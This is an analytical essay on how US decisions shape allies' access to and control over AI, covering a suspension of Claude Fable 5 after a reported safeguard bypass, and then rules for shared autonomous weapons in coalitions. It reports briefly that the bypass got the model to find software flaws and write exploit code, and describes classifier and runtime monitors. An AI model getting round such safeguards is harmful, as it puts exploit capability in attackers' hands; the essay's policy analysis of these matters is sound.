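Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Under these controls, letting a foreign employee in Boston use the model can count as an export. The guide also warns companies to look for indirect uses. For example, a firm in Oslo might have bought sales software that automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model, and learned that it depended on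 the model only when the software failed.

The order probably did little practical harm because the models were three days old and few organisations could have come to rely on them. There is no sign that it disrupted a military system, and MSS NATO is not known to use an Anthropic model. An order against a model that allied forces had used for a year would do much more damage.

### What changed before Washington lifted the order

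The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration.

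Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the behaviour in Amazon's report fell within this margin and amounted to routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. When a request is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary coding and debugging.

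The government lifted the order after the new classifier was introduced. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in saying so, reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards too, it is harder to see why foreigners had to lose access for eighteen days.

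Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic does not name the institute among those who tested the new classifier, although the institute may have tested it privately.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department, working with Anthropic, had examined and approved the model to ensure "alignment across the US Government", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The quoted words seem to mean only that American agencies had to agree with each other, and neither version mentions the agreement of an ally.

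### Whose safety norm it was

The order restricted who could use a model, and this rule briefly met all three conditions for a norm to have travelled. Allied governments would not have barred their own citizens, they had no copy of the model themselves, and their citizens stopped using it. The rule ended on 30 June, but allies now know that Washington can reimpose it in an evening.

The classifier has lasted longer. It reflects a judgement about how many harmless requests are worth blocking to stop a harmful one. As an invented example, suppose that users send 10,000 requests a day about software flaws and that 10 come from attackers. The old classifier stops 9 of the 10 and blocks 300 harmless requests, while the new one stops all 10 and blocks 500. To stop one more attack, the new classifier keeps 200 more harmless requests from being answered by the better model. A country with a large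 cyber agency might accept that trade-off, but one whose hospitals rely on a few overworked engineers might not.

In June one government judged the risk, one company changed the model, and the change reached users in every allied country. It is less clear whether the allies wanted something different. No allied government is known to have asked for a different setting, and Britain's testers might have recommended the same change. Dissatisfied customers could also use another company's model. The classifier therefore only weakly meets the preference and difficulty conditions, even though it changed what engineers in Oslo and Rome could get from Fable 5.

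Another of Fable 5's safeguards is more likely to conflict with allied preferences. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the protections, and it admits that this hurts it with customers. Canada's defence researchers had listed privacy among their main concerns about new military technology, and the German cyber commander objected to letting a private company's staff near military data. An ally that wants the model has to accept the 30-day retention. Anthropic set this rule itself, for a good reason, before the government intervened.

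### Whether the order was justified

The government had a real security concern. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using one of the most capable hacking tools in existence, and officials had just learned of a way past them. In the first few hours, they could not know how much the bypass exposed. Anthropic had also spent months describing this class of model as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote on X that a company that calls its product a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. The parties resolved the matter in eighteen days, and the model came back with better protection against the reported method.

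Export law may also explain why the order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian hacker. It gives the Commerce Department power over transfers to foreigners, and may have been the quickest legal tool available on a Friday evening. But the department can distinguish between countries, as it did in the November chip rule. It could have exempted close allies, or at least restored their access on 26 June, when it restored access for the American organisations.

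The case against the order is stronger on procedure. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence. There is no sign that Washington consulted its allies, although Britain's institute was an obvious body to ask, having worked on the same safeguards. Allied governments also had no obvious place to appeal, since the decision to restore access came from talks between a department and a company. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode, according to a blog post by the email company Paubox.

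The order probably did little to stop attackers, because weaker models could do the same things. This conclusion depends on Anthropic's own tests, which anyone can check because most of the models it compared are public. Some critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing "any lawful use" in February. Ball said he could not tell whether the motive was that or extreme caution about national security. This uncertainty is itself a problem for an ally, which cannot plan around a risk without knowing what triggers it.

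Public reaction in allied countries focused on their dependence on American models. In Australia, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted an expert who expected the order to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. The order fits the European argument that allies need advanced models of their own, but France and Germany were already planning their own military platforms before it was issued.

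The order may also have hurt the export programme. The day before it, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That strategy depends on buyers trusting the US government not to cut off their access.

### The standards that followed

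Anthropic responded by offering the US government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before a wide release. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to set aside computing power for government research. An ally may benefit from better testing, but Anthropic made these promises to Washington, and American officials will decide what to test for and will see the results first.

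Even Americans have had trouble finding out how their government reviews frontier models. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary review framework that supports his executive order of 2 June. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. An allied ministry would also have trouble finding out why Washington might block a model, and it has less standing to complain.

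Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

1. how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
4. how easily others could discover it.

Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. With such a scale, the government might have asked for a new classifier and left the models running. But none of the four criteria covers who would be hurt. A bypass that only helped an attacker break into the software that controls Estonia's water supply would score low for breadth, yet Estonia would regard it as an emergency. An Estonian in the drafting group would probably raise this, but the companies have invited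 others in industry to join, not governments.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further because it concerns how companies govern themselves. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight and to both internal and external audits.

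These commitments will affect allies even if no foreign government signs them. A company normally runs one version of a model for customers everywhere, so if its internal controls lead it to delay a release or tighten a classifier, a user in Copenhagen gets the same result as one in Chicago. Allies may benefit without giving anything up. Most could not have demanded outside audits on their own, and good controls against model theft and misbehavior protect everyone.

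Allies have no formal voice in what the commitments require. The parties are one government and six companies, and the accord assigns oversight to boards, whose directors answer mainly to shareholders. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. Doing so through a federal regulation could help foreign governments a little, because agencies usually have to invite public comments. For example, anyone abroad can comment on the November chip rule for 60 days, although it took effect immediately.

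The EU has some influence through its AI Act, but the Act doesn't cover military uses. For those, an ally has to rely on its purchasing contract, which could include a right to see the auditors' reports. Britain's defence ministry is a large enough customer to get such terms from an American company, while Estonia's might have to buy jointly with others. Neither ministry's contract could stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

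## Whose rules apply when allied AI systems act together

A country can have secure access to its AI systems and control all their settings, yet still not know which rules will apply when those systems work with an ally's. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Burak Oktenli (2026) imagines two NATO allies that have different authority thresholds but share one kill chain, the sequence of steps from detecting a target to destroying it. The chain runs too fast for a person to review each attack properly. Oktenli asks "whose threshold governs, and who is accountable when they disagree?"

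Allies may disagree about more than whether a person must authorise each attack. A third ally might treat the same shot as routine self-defence that needs no specific permission. Existing texts do not settle which rule applies. For example, the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, requires operators to follow "applicable rules of engagement", but in a coalition it may be unclear whose rules apply.

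A coalition's commander normally decides whose rules apply. Oktenli replies that allies build these chains to act faster than a commander can, whereas NATO's targeting doctrine relies on a deliberate series of decision points. A commander indeed can't decide each shot in time, but the commander, or the governments that made the appointment, can still choose beforehand which rule the system will follow. Oktenli's own proposal depends on somebody doing so.

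Allies are already practising with shared autonomous systems. In February 2026, more than 200 people tested about thirty of them on Australia's east coast in an exercise held by AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Global Security Review, the three navies had controlled one another's autonomous craft in earlier exercises in the series. Oktenli concedes that mismatched thresholds are "not yet a live crisis".

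### Oktenli's proposal

He wants allies to take these steps:

1. Before they field a shared autonomous system, each state declares its authority threshold in a form that software can read.
2. The system applies the most restrictive threshold that any participant has declared.
3. The system logs which threshold it applied at the moment it acted.
4. The allies practise disagreements over thresholds in their exercises.

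His article in Geopolitical Monitor a month earlier gives a more detailed design, in which software recalculates the coalition's limit whenever a state joins, changes its declared rules or moves from a patrol to open fighting. The limit can differ by task, so a group that intercepts missiles may have more freedom than one that delivers supplies.

The design also requires enough states to sign a strike order electronically before it is valid, using keys that each keeps in its own hardware. One signature could be enough to intercept a confirmed incoming missile, because there is no time to ask anyone else. An attack on a kind of target that the allies had vetted in advance might need signatures from a majority of states, and any other attack might need them from all.

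Each state keeps its own classified log and gives its partners only a hash, a short code computed from the log's contents. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so an agreed inspector could confirm that a record existed and was intact without reading it. If communications fail, the coalition's authority shrinks to the most conservative level that its trusted members can jointly support, and it is restored only after new authorisation.

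### One hour with three allies

In this invented example, allies A, B and C defend a stretch of coast with a shared system. The software combines data from all their sensors into tracks and gives each track a confidence score, which estimates how likely the tracked object is to be hostile. In one hour, 60 tracks score above 0.80, and 25 of those score above 0.95.

A's weapons fire automatically on tracks above 0.80, and C's fire automatically on tracks above 0.95. B requires an officer to approve each attack, and its officer has time to approve 10 in the hour. Of the 60 tracks above 0.80, 51 are attackers and 9 (15 percent) are harmless objects, such as fishing boats or civilian drones. The harmless share is 4 percent for tracks above 0.95 and 5 percent for those that B's officer approves.

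| Default rule | Attacks | Harmless objects attacked | Attackers left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rule for everyone (most permissive) | 60 | 9 | 0 |
| Each firing state's own rule | 45 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| C's rule for everyone | 25 | 1 | 27 |
| B's rule for everyone (strictest) | 10 | 0.5 | 41.5 |

Fractional counts are averages over many such hours. In the second row, the software sends half the tracks to A's launchers, 30 percent to B's and 20 percent to C's. Each receives the same mix of scores. A receives 30 tracks and attacks them all, 4.5 of them wrongly. B receives 18, and its officer approves 10, with 0.5 errors. C receives 12, of which 5 score above 0.95, with 0.2 errors.

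The sensors, weapons and national laws are the same in every row. Changing only the default multiplies attacks by six and errors by eighteen.

The best default depends on how much worse a government considers attacking a harmless object than letting an attacker through. If it is twice as bad, A's rule gives the best result. C's rule is the best of the four if it is between about 4 and 29 times as bad, and B's is best if it is 50 times as bad. Under Oktenli's default, C's rule would not apply, because B's is stricter.

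States could also disagree about whether B's rule is the strictest. It requires a person to approve attacks, but the attacks B's officer approves are wrong slightly more often than C's automatic ones. A state that cares most about error rates would call C's rule stricter, while Oktenli's design ranks rules by how much authority they give the machine. The allies could combine the rules and show the officer only tracks above 0.95. That would still allow 10 attacks an hour and probably bring the errors below 4 percent.

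The thresholds are invented, but soldiers have given similar numbers. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, a US Army laboratory survey, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. They wanted at least 60 percent, and the averages were between 70 and 80 percent. In a separate questionnaire, soldiers wanted at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some suggested 100 percent for friendly forces and civilians. Although most respondents were American, some would never use a fully autonomous weapon and others would leave every decision to it. An ally's official threshold may therefore be a poor guide to what its own officers would do.

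### Objections to each default

Under the strictest rule, the most cautious ally can veto everyone else's attacks. This protects B's law, but in the example it means about 41 attackers are not attacked in an hour. Mike Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, argues in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025) that a war against an equal opponent would overwhelm NATO's present targeting system. He wants the alliance to handle hundreds of strikes a day and delegate authority for them in advance. Hart works for Oracle, which sells cloud computing, but NATO's own planners share his concern. NATO Allied Command Transformation is developing a targeting project meant to let the alliance decide and act "at machine speed".

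An enemy that knew B's officer could approve only 10 attacks an hour would send more than 10 drones. Oktenli warns that adversaries can probe for mismatched thresholds, yet he also suggests that allies publish theirs. Allies could instead share them only with each other, but an enemy might still infer them from which provocations get a response. An enemy could also exploit his design by jamming the links, because weapons get less freedom when the links fail, which may be just when an attack begins. He accepts this because the alternative is to let machines act on permission that nobody can confirm.

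His signature scheme partly resolves the objection. If one state's signature is enough to intercept an incoming missile, A can stop most of the attackers in the example without waiting for B's officer. This works only if B has agreed to automatic interception, because the coalition's limit for that task still cannot exceed what its most cautious member allows.

The scheme could let other members approve an offensive strike that B opposes. In one of Oktenli's illustrations, the United States, Japan, India and Australia patrol together, and two of the four can authorise an attack on a kind of target they vetted beforehand. The coalition could then carry out a strike that both Japan and India opposed. Oktenli could reply that they had already accepted that category of attack. But in Afghanistan, a government could accept a mission and still use its red card to veto a particular target.

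If A owns half the launchers, it can also avoid the strictest rule by taking them out of the shared system and firing them under its own rule. B's veto therefore lasts only as long as A gains more from sharing than from acting alone, as in the bargaining model. A default to the strictest rule would carry a norm from the smaller ally to the dominant one, the opposite of the usual direction, but only while the dominant ally stayed in the shared system.

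The most permissive rule commits B to 50 more attacks than its own rule would have allowed. Oktenli describes an ally that learns afterwards that it took part in a strike its own law forbids. If A's government explained the rule beforehand and B joined anyway, B has given some consent, though its officers may still be breaking the law at home. The allies could also end up with a permissive default without choosing it, if they adopt a system with a single setting and leave it as the supplier delivered it.

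Allies can also fire on each other by mistake. Second Line of Defense's *Coalition of the Unwilling* reports that in March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members survived. US Central Command called it friendly fire. Whether or not software contributed, a lower threshold for automatic fire makes such mistakes more likely unless other safeguards prevent them.

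Letting each firing state apply its own rule gives B no say when A's missile destroys a target that B's radar found, though this seems the fairest arrangement because each government answers for its own weapons. The result also depends on how the software assigns targets. If it offers A's launchers every track that B or C declines, A attacks those 15 tracks as well, so all 60 come under attack and the errors return to 9. A's weapons then hit objects that B's officer examined and rejected.

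In Afghanistan, other troops could also carry out an operation after one contingent had refused it, but somebody had to ask them. The software could instead attach B's refusal to the track so that nobody attacks it, which would return the allies to the strictest rule for that track. A weaker version would show A's officer B's refusal and reasons and require the officer to decide.

### Who answers for a shared strike

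Oktenli names three parties that could be responsible: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors and data led to the attack, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. His log would record which threshold applied, but not which party is responsible for the result.

The legal position is clearest for the state that fired. States are responsible for what their armed forces do, even when a machine carries out one of the steps. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, doubts that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap". Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that researchers have studied this area of law relatively little.

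For a state that only helped, the main rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16, Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* summarises the conditions:

- The other state must actually commit the unlawful act.
- The helping state must intend this.
- The help must contribute significantly, though it need not be essential.
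- The act must be one that would also have been unlawful for the helping state.

A state that meets these conditions is responsible only for its help, not for the whole act. Moynihan (2016) lists recent controversies over such help, including states that let the forces invading Iraq in 2003 cross their territory and states accused of assisting American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan.

Suppose B's radar detects a fishing boat, the software scores it at 0.83, and A's missile sinks it automatically. A has not necessarily broken the law of war, which allows for honest mistakes by forces that took the precautions they could. Even if A did break it, B would probably not be responsible under Article 16, because although B's data contributed significantly, B did not intend anyone to sink a fishing boat.

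That conclusion is uncertain, because the article itself mentions only "knowledge of the circumstances" and the requirement of intention comes from the commission's commentary. Lawyers disagree about how much a helping state has to know or intend. After six months of logs showing that 15 percent of A's automatic attacks hit harmless objects, B would find it harder to claim that it did not know. A shared log would help hold allies to account, so a cautious government might not want to receive one.

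Article 16 doesn't cover most disagreements over thresholds, though. If B's radar finds a real enemy warship and A's missile automatically destroys it, A has done nothing unlawful, so B cannot be responsible for assisting. Yet B's government may have forbidden its own forces to attack without an officer's approval, and its radar has helped A attack without such approval. The Ottawa Convention bans assistance with landmines directly, but no comparable treaty requires human approval of each attack, so B would have to protect its rule through an agreement with A.

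### Putting national rules into software

A shared system can apply a national rule only if it is written in terms the software can check. Rules based on a confidence score, an area on a map or a time limit are easy to write this way. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence.

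A machine can check that five seconds have passed, but not whether the officer spent them thinking. In the example, an officer could satisfy the rule for all 60 tracks in five minutes by spending five seconds on each. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues for something closer to B's practice, with human control extending to speed and scale and systems staying within what their users can mentally handle. A rule of that kind also needs a number, such as a limit of 10 approvals an hour, and allies would probably disagree about it.

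Identical answers on a form can hide a disagreement. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, has a data format that turns questions about oversight into standard fields. One field records whether an autonomous system allows for human judgment, and another records whether the commander has designated someone to exercise it, if this is required. A and B could both answer yes to the first, even if A's officer watches a screen while missiles launch and B's officer approves each launch.

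The same difficulty arises when Oktenli's design matches one state's levels of authority to another's. He suggests that American supervised autonomy, in which a person can veto an attack, maps "cleanly" onto a partner's level that requires a person to be able to override the system. A partner that expects its officers to consider every attack might disagree. Whoever writes the table of equivalents makes a choice about the use of force. If the dominant partner supplies the software, its engineers may well draft that table.

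The allies may also disagree about the legal categories. Belgium recorded a reservation in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's joint targeting doctrine, about a diagram that shows self-defence and the law of armed conflict as partly separate boxes. Belgium holds that the law of armed conflict still applies in self-defence, and wants that law's box extended. If a programmer built the diagram into software, the system might skip checks that Belgium considers obligatory whenever a shot was labelled "self-defence". Human officers can work around the diagram because they know about the reservation.

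*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to a legally responsible person and checking each of its acts against contracts and laws as they stand at that moment. In the paper's version for defence, a mission plan becomes a set of executable clauses, and the system may use force only if every designated officer's check agrees. This rule has the same effect as Oktenli's strictest default. Some clauses, such as "inside this area", are deterministic, meaning the software can settle them by a fixed test. Others require it to interpret words, for example to decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

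The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a more modest approach, runtime assurance. A separate monitor watches the autonomy software, keeps it within limits that testers have checked, and returns control to a person if the software exceeds them. The monitor does not need to interpret the law. But reviewers still have trouble with secret commercial algorithms, jamming that disrupts sensors, and updates that outpace their documentation.

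Updates can also change the effect of a declared threshold. Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that small changes to training data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. Suppose an update makes the software in the example more confident, so that 40 of the same 60 tracks now score above 0.95. C's rule now permits 15 more attacks an hour, even though its declared threshold is the same.

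C would do better to declare the highest error rate it accepts and require the allies to measure the actual rate on a shared test after every update. It would then need a say in what the test contains and would have to persuade its partners to wait for the results.

### What allies have tried

Allied artillery units already pass targets to each other, but their procedures are far from what Oktenli proposes. Modern War Institute's *Coalition Fires Quick Reference* (2025) explains how to send a fire mission from TOPAZ, a Polish system, to American ones. The sender checks that the message has a target number, a grid position, the ammunition, the method of control and brief remarks. None of these fields records which state's rule the target satisfied. A security gateway between the networks automatically removes free text, so a caveat typed by a Polish officer might never reach the Americans.

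Research on shared machine-readable rules predates the present argument. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation* (2019) concerns coalition systems that adapt their own policies within constraints set by "a managing party or the collective vision of the coalition". This leaves Oktenli's question open, since the managing party could be the dominant ally. The researchers were still building realistic scenarios for testing such systems.

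A newer design applies each state's own rules. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that travels with an AI agent and lists what it may do, what it must not do and what evidence it must keep. *Boundary Crossing*, a page on Mavračić's company website, describes three coalition drones, each carrying its own country's rules of engagement. One finds a possible target near a boundary between jurisdictions, 47 seconds after new rules have arrived. Its card blocks the attack, locks the weapon and alerts the commander, while the other two drones continue under their own rules. The scenario is invented, and the page offers a workshop to customers, so it is not evidence that the method works. It also omits the hard case, in which one of the other drones has a looser rule and a clear shot.

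Swapping an aircraft's control software in flight appears feasible. The Lieber Institute reports that in April 2026 the American company Northrop Grumman flew its Talon IQ test aircraft for three hours while control passed between autonomy programs from three companies. A coalition drone might similarly switch to the rules of whichever state was commanding it. But the test involved suppliers' programs, not national rules, and switching national rules would also require the allies to agree on when command had changed hands.

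The most relevant exercise with published results is Autonomous Warrior, which Australia hosted at Jervis Bay in November 2018. Scientists from the Five Eyes countries connected 22 components from 14 organisations into one control system. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that one operator managed 17 unmanned craft, six real and 11 simulated.

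The team ran six live trials, covering smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base. An experienced operator ran the system while seven military experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States observed and rated it. In seven simulated trials of an hour each, the experts operated the system themselves and dealt with 35 tasks. They completed more than 92 percent of the mission on average and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. Six of the seven saw great value in the concept, but their trust in the system varied. They dropped some less important tasks when busy.

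An operator who dealt with intruders one at a time, spending 100 seconds on each, would handle about 36 an hour. That is faster than B's officer but too slow for the 60 tracks in the example. Responding to an intruder is also easier than deciding whether an attack is lawful.

One component of the allied system came close to encoding a rule on the use of force. It guided the operator through the steps of an attack, including positive identification of the target and an estimate of harm to civilians, and did not release a weapon until every step was complete. Participants ranked it among the system's three main strengths and considered it the most trustworthy part. But the rules of engagement were built in, so the operator apparently worked with one agreed set instead of choosing between those of different states. Pongracic and colleagues say they measured weapon accuracy and rule violations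 but report no figures for either.

No public exercise appears to have tested two different national thresholds in one system and recorded the results. Allies could do this cheaply in simulation by replaying the same hour of tracks under each threshold, with officers from several states at the controls. They could count attacks, errors and missed attackers, and measure how long an officer takes to refuse and whether the refusal reaches the other launchers. They could also ask every participant which state was responsible for each wrong attack. If the answers differed, governments would have a list of cases to settle before they connected real weapons.
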